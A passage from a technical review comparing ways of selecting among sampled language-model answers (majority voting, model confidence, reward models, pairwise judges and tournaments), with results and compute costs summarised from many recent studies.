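#### A model's confidence in its own answers

P(True), the best score in the tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, comes from asking the generator about its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed six open models a question and an answer, with the answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, and then asked how confident the model was.

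On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the models gave the same answers more confidence when those answers appeared as the models' own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a rating in words. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with smaller differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

When the models appeared to have written the answers themselves, their confidence rose most visibly for wrong answers that they had rightly given almost no confidence when a user appeared to propose them. Confidence in some of these answers rose to as much as 60%. This narrows the confidence gap between correct and wrong answers, whereas an equal rise for every answer would not affect selection. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence and requires no extra computation.

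Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration, not how well the scores ranked several answers to the same question, so their results do not show how much selection would improve. They also had the models rate every option of each MMLU question, including many that the models would never have chosen. Their results apply to the confidence a model reports when asked, not directly to self-certainty or DeepConf's scores.

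In newer reasoning models, even the average relation between confidence and correctness may be weak. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on factual multiple-choice questions. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.07, and a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 57% of the time. They attribute this to overconfidence that builds up during long reasoning. The study mainly tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, and it did not select among samples.

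### Training a model to raise its own confidence

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to be more confident makes it more accurate, as it should if confidence were a reliable sign of correctness. The three rewards were self-certainty, low token entropy and average log-probability, all computed from the model's own probabilities without an answer key.

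Several small Qwen models were trained on 7,500 competition problems. At each step, a model wrote 8 solutions to each of 128 problems, and the update made solutions with above-average confidence more likely. After training, accuracy was measured on AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GSM8K.

Most base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, improved for about the first 20 steps, or roughly 20,000 solutions, and at that stage matched or beat models that learned from correct answers. Their accuracy then declined, sometimes to below the starting level, and some training runs collapsed, with responses suddenly becoming very short. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialised in mathematics and kept improving throughout. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

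Zhang and colleagues found that the early gains came mainly from following instructions better, while reasoning improved only a little. Their explanation is that a base model spreads its probability over many continuations, including unhelpful ones, so concentrating it on the most likely ones helps at first. A model that has already had such training has less to gain. To test this, they blended the weights of base and instruction-trained models in different proportions and trained each blend in the same way.

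A plausible cause of the later decline is that words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often appear where the next token is uncertain, became rarer as training lowered entropy. Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that losing such words could reduce accuracy. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct solutions, all written without expressions of doubt, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

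Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that training on any of the three rewards lowers entropy. Confidence can therefore keep rising after accuracy starts to fall, the same overoptimization pattern that Gao and colleagues found with a separate reward model. Confidence was a useful target only while training was still teaching the model to express knowledge it already had.

As with a judge, selection puts much less pressure on a confidence score than training does, so we can't tell from the training results at what pool size selection would begin to do harm. The results still matter for anyone who plans to both train on confidence and select by it. A generator trained to be confident would presumably write more uniform answers with uniformly high scores, so a selection rule would have less difference between correct and wrong answers to use.

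## Which selection rule wins at equal compute?

A confidence score takes almost no extra compute, but a judge needs extra calls, and that compute could generate more samples instead. In most of the comparisons so far, every rule chose from the same pool of N answers, so the compute used for judging wasn't counted. A compute-matched comparison gives every rule the same total budget for generating and judging.

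### What each rule costs

The table shows the number of model calls for a pool of N candidates. K is the number of comparisons per pair or, for a judge that reads one answer at a time, the number of verdicts per answer. In a forward pass, a reward model reads an answer once and outputs a number without writing text.

| Rule | Model calls | With N = 64 and K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | N | 64 |
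| Generator's confidence | N | 64 |
| Scalar reward model | N, plus N forward passes | 64, plus 64 passes |
| Knockout tournament | N + K(N - 1) | 316 |
| Separate verdicts on each answer | N + KN | 320 |
| Full round-robin | N + K·N(N - 1)/2 | 8,128 |

Suppose a generator gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and its other answers all differ from one another. A majority vote among 64 samples is right about 68% of the time. A knockout with 64 candidates that is right 75% of the time is more accurate than that vote, but it takes 316 calls. A majority vote among 316 samples is right about 85% of the time.

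Extra samples don't always help a vote this much, because on many questions a few dozen samples already settle the vote, sometimes on a wrong answer.

The number of calls is also only a rough measure of compute, because the judge reads two answers per comparison. If every answer is 1,000 tokens long and the judge writes 500 tokens per verdict, the judge reads 504,000 tokens and writes 126,000 over the knockout's 252 comparisons, while the generator writes only 64,000. If reading a token takes a fifth as much compute as writing one, the knockout takes about 4.5 times as much compute as a vote on the same pool. With a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer and a judge that reads only the final 1,000, the ratio falls to about 1.4. It rises to about 5 if the judge also writes 10,000 tokens per verdict.

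Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons, so the knockout in the example would take 568 calls. The number doesn't double if K already includes both orders, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

Waiting time is a separate cost. After the sampling, a full round-robin adds one more step and a knockout with 64 candidates adds six.

### Voting against a judge that reads one answer at a time

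Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with generative verification. In this method, a language model reads one solution, reasons about it in writing and answers whether it is correct. It does this V times per solution, and the solution with the highest average probability of "yes" wins. If a verification is λ times as long as a solution, the cost of S solutions, measured in solutions, is

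C = S(1 + λV).

With λ = 2 and V = 32, each verified solution takes as much compute as 65 unverified ones. Verifying four solutions therefore takes as much compute as voting among 260.

On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 verifications per solution matched a majority vote over four times as many solutions. But when the compute spent on verification was counted, verification needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. In the table, which shows results for other models and tests, "trained" means that the researchers trained the verifier for the task, and "prompted" means that they used the generator as the verifier without further training.

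| Generator and verifier | Test | Compute needed to match voting | Best reported gain over voting | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
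| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting wins at small budgets because another sample helps more than another check. It stops improving at around 128 solutions, and verification overtakes it only after that. Verification helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with relative gains of up to 30%, probably because the most common answer to them is more often wrong.

Several of the gains are too small to trust. A gain of 2.5% is less than one problem on AIME 2025 and less than two of the 64 GPQA questions tested. The finding that voting wins at small budgets is better supported, since it held for every model and test. The compute formula counts only the tokens that the models write, and leaving out the compute used to read solutions favours verification, if anything.

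Singhi and colleagues also found that, for a budget C, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split is therefore about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each. The first exponent is close to the 0.6 that OpenDeepThink found for the pool size in a tournament.

These results are about separate verdicts, so they do not establish how a tournament would perform. Chen and colleagues' knockout tournament beat larger majority votes on GPQA with fewer calls, though not with every model.

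*Best-of-∞* (2025) also compared the rules on identical samples. With five answers per question, the model chose among its own answers either through a tournament of pairwise comparisons or by reading all five at once. On two AIME competitions, the tournament reached 87.5% and 91.3%, against 88.8% and 92.9% for majority voting. In a separate test, reading all five reached 72.9% and 80.4%, against 76.7% and 80.0% for majority voting. Most of these differences are within the reported margins of error. But both kinds of judging use more compute than voting, so similar accuracy favors voting.

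#### Counting tokens in different ways

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a more elaborate checker. One model rewrites a solution as a list of small steps, each with a justification, and judges check every step. The system either certifies the answer or declines to give one, so it is evaluated by its precision (the share of certified answers that are correct) at a given coverage (the share of questions it answers).

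On 100 GPQA questions, the system wrote 44,761 tokens per question and read 71,628. An ordinary solution took 5,284 written tokens and 795 read tokens. The system therefore used as much compute as about 8 ordinary solutions if only written tokens count, and about 19 if all tokens count equally. The true figure is between the two, because reading a token takes some compute, but less than writing one.

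The comparison with 8 solutions used voting as a filter that answers only when enough samples agree. At 35% coverage, precision was 87.6% for the proof checker and 82.9% for voting. The uncertainty interval for the difference ran from 8.2 points in favour of voting to 18.5 points in favour of the checker, so the test did not show which was more precise. With 30 samples, voting used 1.57 times as many tokens as the checker and reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage.

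The checker might do better if it worked as intended. In a diagnostic run of a related configuration, 52 of the 88 completed questions ended without any judge seeing a proof, because the rewriting step kept producing invalid output. Gupta and colleagues also point out that certification, unlike a vote, returns a proof that people can inspect. But an outside model that checked the certified proofs without seeing the answer key accepted only 61% to 68% of them.

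### Cheap scorers joined to votes

A reward model uses far less compute than a judge that reasons in writing. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to score mathematics solutions and used it to choose among answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 1,434 seconds on one graphics processor, and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. Scoring added 2% to the arithmetic operations needed to generate the solutions. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, took over 50% more operations than generating them.

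They tested three ways of using the scores. The first returns the solution with the highest score. The second adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The third, pessimistic verification, gives answer a the value

average score of a - α · ln N / (n_a + 1),

where n_a is the number of solutions with that answer and α is 0.5. With 32 samples, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times. A single solution with a score of 0.95 is therefore worth 0.08, while an answer with ten solutions that average 0.6 is worth 0.44. This avoids the problem that Kang and colleagues met when they averaged self-certainty, where one high-scoring solution could win by itself.

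| Rule, with 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Largest total score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Choosing the highest score did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests. As the pool grew, its accuracy on AIME soon levelled off and sometimes fell, which fits the earlier evidence on reward models. The two combined rules beat voting on every test, by 0.5 to 2.5 points, with almost no extra compute.

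Montgomery and colleagues compared the combined rules with Heimdall at equal budgets and report a lead of up to 15.3 points on AIME 2025. That lead is less impressive than it sounds because it applies to a budget of 13.8 minutes. By their own timings, Heimdall could then generate and check only one solution, while the faster scorer had time for a pool of 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could check a pool of four, the lead was 2.8 points, and above 22.5 minutes Heimdall was ahead. Like Singhi and colleagues, they found that a judge that reasons in writing, such as Heimdall, is worth using only once more samples have stopped helping.

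Results from Hua and colleagues allow a rough comparison of votes, confidence and a reward model at one compute budget. They drew 64 to 128 samples per problem from two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models and weighted the votes either by perplexity or by the scores of a process reward model of the same size. The reward model uses about as much compute to read a solution as the generator uses to write it, so scoring half a pool of samples takes about as much compute as generating the other half. The table gives accuracy averaged over three mathematics tests.

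| Rule | InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | DeepSeek-Math-RL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, full pool | 29.4% | 33.1% |
| Votes weighted by perplexity, full pool | 29.7% | 33.2% |
| Votes weighted by the reward model, half the pool | 35.5% | 38.7% |

The reward model added 5 to 6 points here, while weighting by confidence added almost nothing. Both generators are weak by current standards, and the reward model was trained specifically for mathematics. The result could differ with a general reward model or on a test outside mathematics.

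### When answers are hard to match

Voting and confidence use the same amount of compute, so comparing them on the same number of sampled answers is already fair. Hua and colleagues' larger test used 32 samples per question and covered programming as well as mathematics and science. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Majority voting | Most self-certain answer | Borda voting by self-certainty |
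|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.5% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 75.7% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 55.9% | 52.7% | 59.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.2% | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 93.9% | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| MBPP (programs) | 94.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 44.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% |

Confidence helped most on LiveCodeBench, where it added nearly 8 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B gained 6 and 3 points on the same test. Confidence probably helped there because correct programs can differ in many ways, which splits their votes. On the competition problems, where final answers can be matched exactly, choosing the most confident answer was sometimes worse than voting, and the mixed rule was a little better than both.

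Agents that use websites have a similar problem, because equivalent actions can be written differently. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B propose several actions at each step of a task, such as clicking a button or typing a search. A small language model grouped equivalent actions before the vote. In other runs, an arbiter (a separate call to the same GPT-OSS model) read the groups and their vote counts and chose one. The researchers counted every token the models read or wrote over a whole task.

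| Rule | WebArena-Lite: success | WebArena-Lite: tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Online-Mind2Web: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority of 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Majority of 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 5 proposals, one arbiter call | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| 5 proposals, ten arbiter calls | 44.6% | 899,000 | 30.7% | 2.1 million |
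| 5 proposals, arbiter only when votes are split | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks have more steps, voting did worse than a single proposal and got worse as proposals were added. Lee and colleagues suspect that equivalent actions still split the vote. An arbiter helped on these tasks, using nearly the same compute as voting among five proposals. On WebArena-Lite, ten arbiter calls did 1.4 points better than a vote among ten proposals with about the same compute, a difference of two or three of the 165 tasks.

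Confidence filtering did little for these agents. The best version of DeepConf reached 43.8% on WebArena-Lite with ten proposals per step, compared with 43.2% for voting. On Online-Mind2Web, DeepConf ranged from 18.3% to 24.7%, below the arbiter.

The arbiter could also do harm when the votes nearly all agreed. In one task, nine out of ten proposals were the same, but the arbiter chose another action and the task failed. Lee and colleagues counted how often the arbiter overruled a clear majority in 495 runs. Runs with no overrulings succeeded 46.9% of the time, those with one 36.6%, and those with two or more 29.6%. Some of this difference may arise because longer tasks are harder and also give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority. But when the researchers grouped tasks by how much the votes disagreed, the arbiter was 4.4 points worse than voting where disagreement was lowest,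 and 4 to 6 points better where it was higher.

They solved this by calling the arbiter only when the votes were split. This gave the best result on both tests, shown in the last row of the table. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several thresholds for disagreement. Averaged over all thresholds, the method reached 45.6% on WebArena-Lite. The Online-Mind2Web results come from a single run, and a language model decided whether each task had succeeded.

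With a weak generator, better sampling can improve accuracy much more than a better selection rule. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a generator with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. A majority vote among eight samples reached 31.6%, self-certainty 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often, raised majority voting to 41.3%. Their own method, which explores different likely continuations instead of sampling at random, reached about 44%.

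### Weak and strong judges

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges by how much they improve a generator's answers. Ten judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters chose among ten answers to each question, from up to eight generators of similar sizes. The questions covered mathematics, programming and instruction following. The judges either compared all 45 pairs in a round-robin or rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the leaderboard uses whichever method worked better for each judge.

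One of the ten answers came from greedy decoding. The score for a judge is

h = (accuracy with the judge - accuracy of the greedy answer) / (accuracy of a perfect selector - accuracy of the greedy answer).

If the greedy answer is right 60% of the time and a perfect selector would be right 90% of the time, a judge that reaches 66% scores 0.2. A negative score means the system would have done better without the judge.

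| Selector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 |
| Greedy answer | 0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | -0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | -0.079 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | -0.107 |
| Themis 8B | -0.149 |
| Random choice | -0.193 |

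The two best judges beat the best reward model, but four of the ten judges did worse than the greedy answer. Small judges could help much larger generators follow instructions, but not with mathematics or programming. Larger judges helped most with mathematics and instruction following, and none reliably improved programs.

Judges that scored similarly on an ordinary test differed a lot in how well they selected answers. On RewardBench, a test made of answer pairs, Skywork-Critic 8B was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70B version. Zhou, Xu and colleagues explain that RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so a judge can often pick the right one from its style. When all the answers come from one generator, this clue mostly disappears, as it probably did in Landesberg's small pilot.

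JETTS compares selectors on the same pool, so it doesn't account for the compute they use, which can be very large for a strong judge. Singhi and colleagues approximate the arithmetic per token as proportional to a model's parameter count. In a round-robin among ten answers, the judge reads the equivalent of 90 answers. If the judge has 70 billion parameters and the generator 8 billion, this reading alone takes about 80 times as much arithmetic as writing the ten answers. A reward model with 8 billion parameters would only double the total arithmetic.

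With the same amount of compute, the 70-billion-parameter model could write about 90 answers of its own. JETTS measures each judge only against the generator's answers, so it does not show whether a large model is more useful as the generator or as a judge of a small model's answers. When the judge is much stronger than the generator, that comparison matters most for someone with a fixed budget.

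The opposite combination, a weak judge with a strong generator, takes little compute but usually fails in mathematics when the judge alone chooses the answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter scorer that Montgomery and colleagues trained did worse than voting on mathematics when used by itself, but it improved the vote of a generator about 20 times its size. When scores are combined with votes in this way, they change the result mainly when the vote is close.

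Training a verifier for the task also saves compute. For Llama-3.1-8B, Singhi and colleagues found that a trained verifier reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute. Their results with the prompted 70B model suggest that a large model can be a useful verifier without this training, though its gains over voting were small.

### Comparisons that are still missing

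None of these studies compares a pairwise tournament, a confidence score and a reward model under the same compute budget. The table shows how close existing comparisons come to an equal-compute test of each pair of rules.

| Rules compared | Closest comparison | Budgets matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting and confidence | Kang and colleagues, Hua and colleagues | Yes, since both cost only the samples |
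| Majority voting and reward model | Montgomery and colleagues | Nearly, with 2% more for the scorer |
| Majority voting and separate verdicts | Singhi and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues | Yes |
| Reward model and separate verdicts | Montgomery and colleagues | Yes, in arithmetic and in time |
| Reward model and confidence | Hua and colleagues | Roughly, if one compares across their tables |
| Majority voting and knockout | Chen and colleagues | In calls, but not in tokens |
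| Reward model and knockout | The PairJudge study, Guan and Du | No, same pool only |
| Reward model and round-robin | Zhou, Xu and colleagues | No, same pool only |
| Confidence and knockout | Lee and colleagues, with an arbiter instead of a knockout | No direct test |

The lack of a test comparing confidence with a knockout tournament matters most for essays, proofs and other answers that a program cannot match to one another. Voting doesn't work on such answers, so a tournament would have to beat the generator's confidence, which requires no extra compute, or a reward model, which has to read each answer once. Nearly all the evidence at equal compute comes from mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, where voting works best.

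A vote followed by a tournament is also worth testing. A knockout between the two most popular answers, run only when their vote counts are close, would need a handful of comparisons instead of 252. The web-agent results suggest that a judge is worth the extra compute in these close cases, and Liu and colleagues' PairJudge already saves comparisons by matching only solutions with different answers. But neither study compared this approach with a vote combined with a low-compute scorer, which is the strongest competitor at small budgets.
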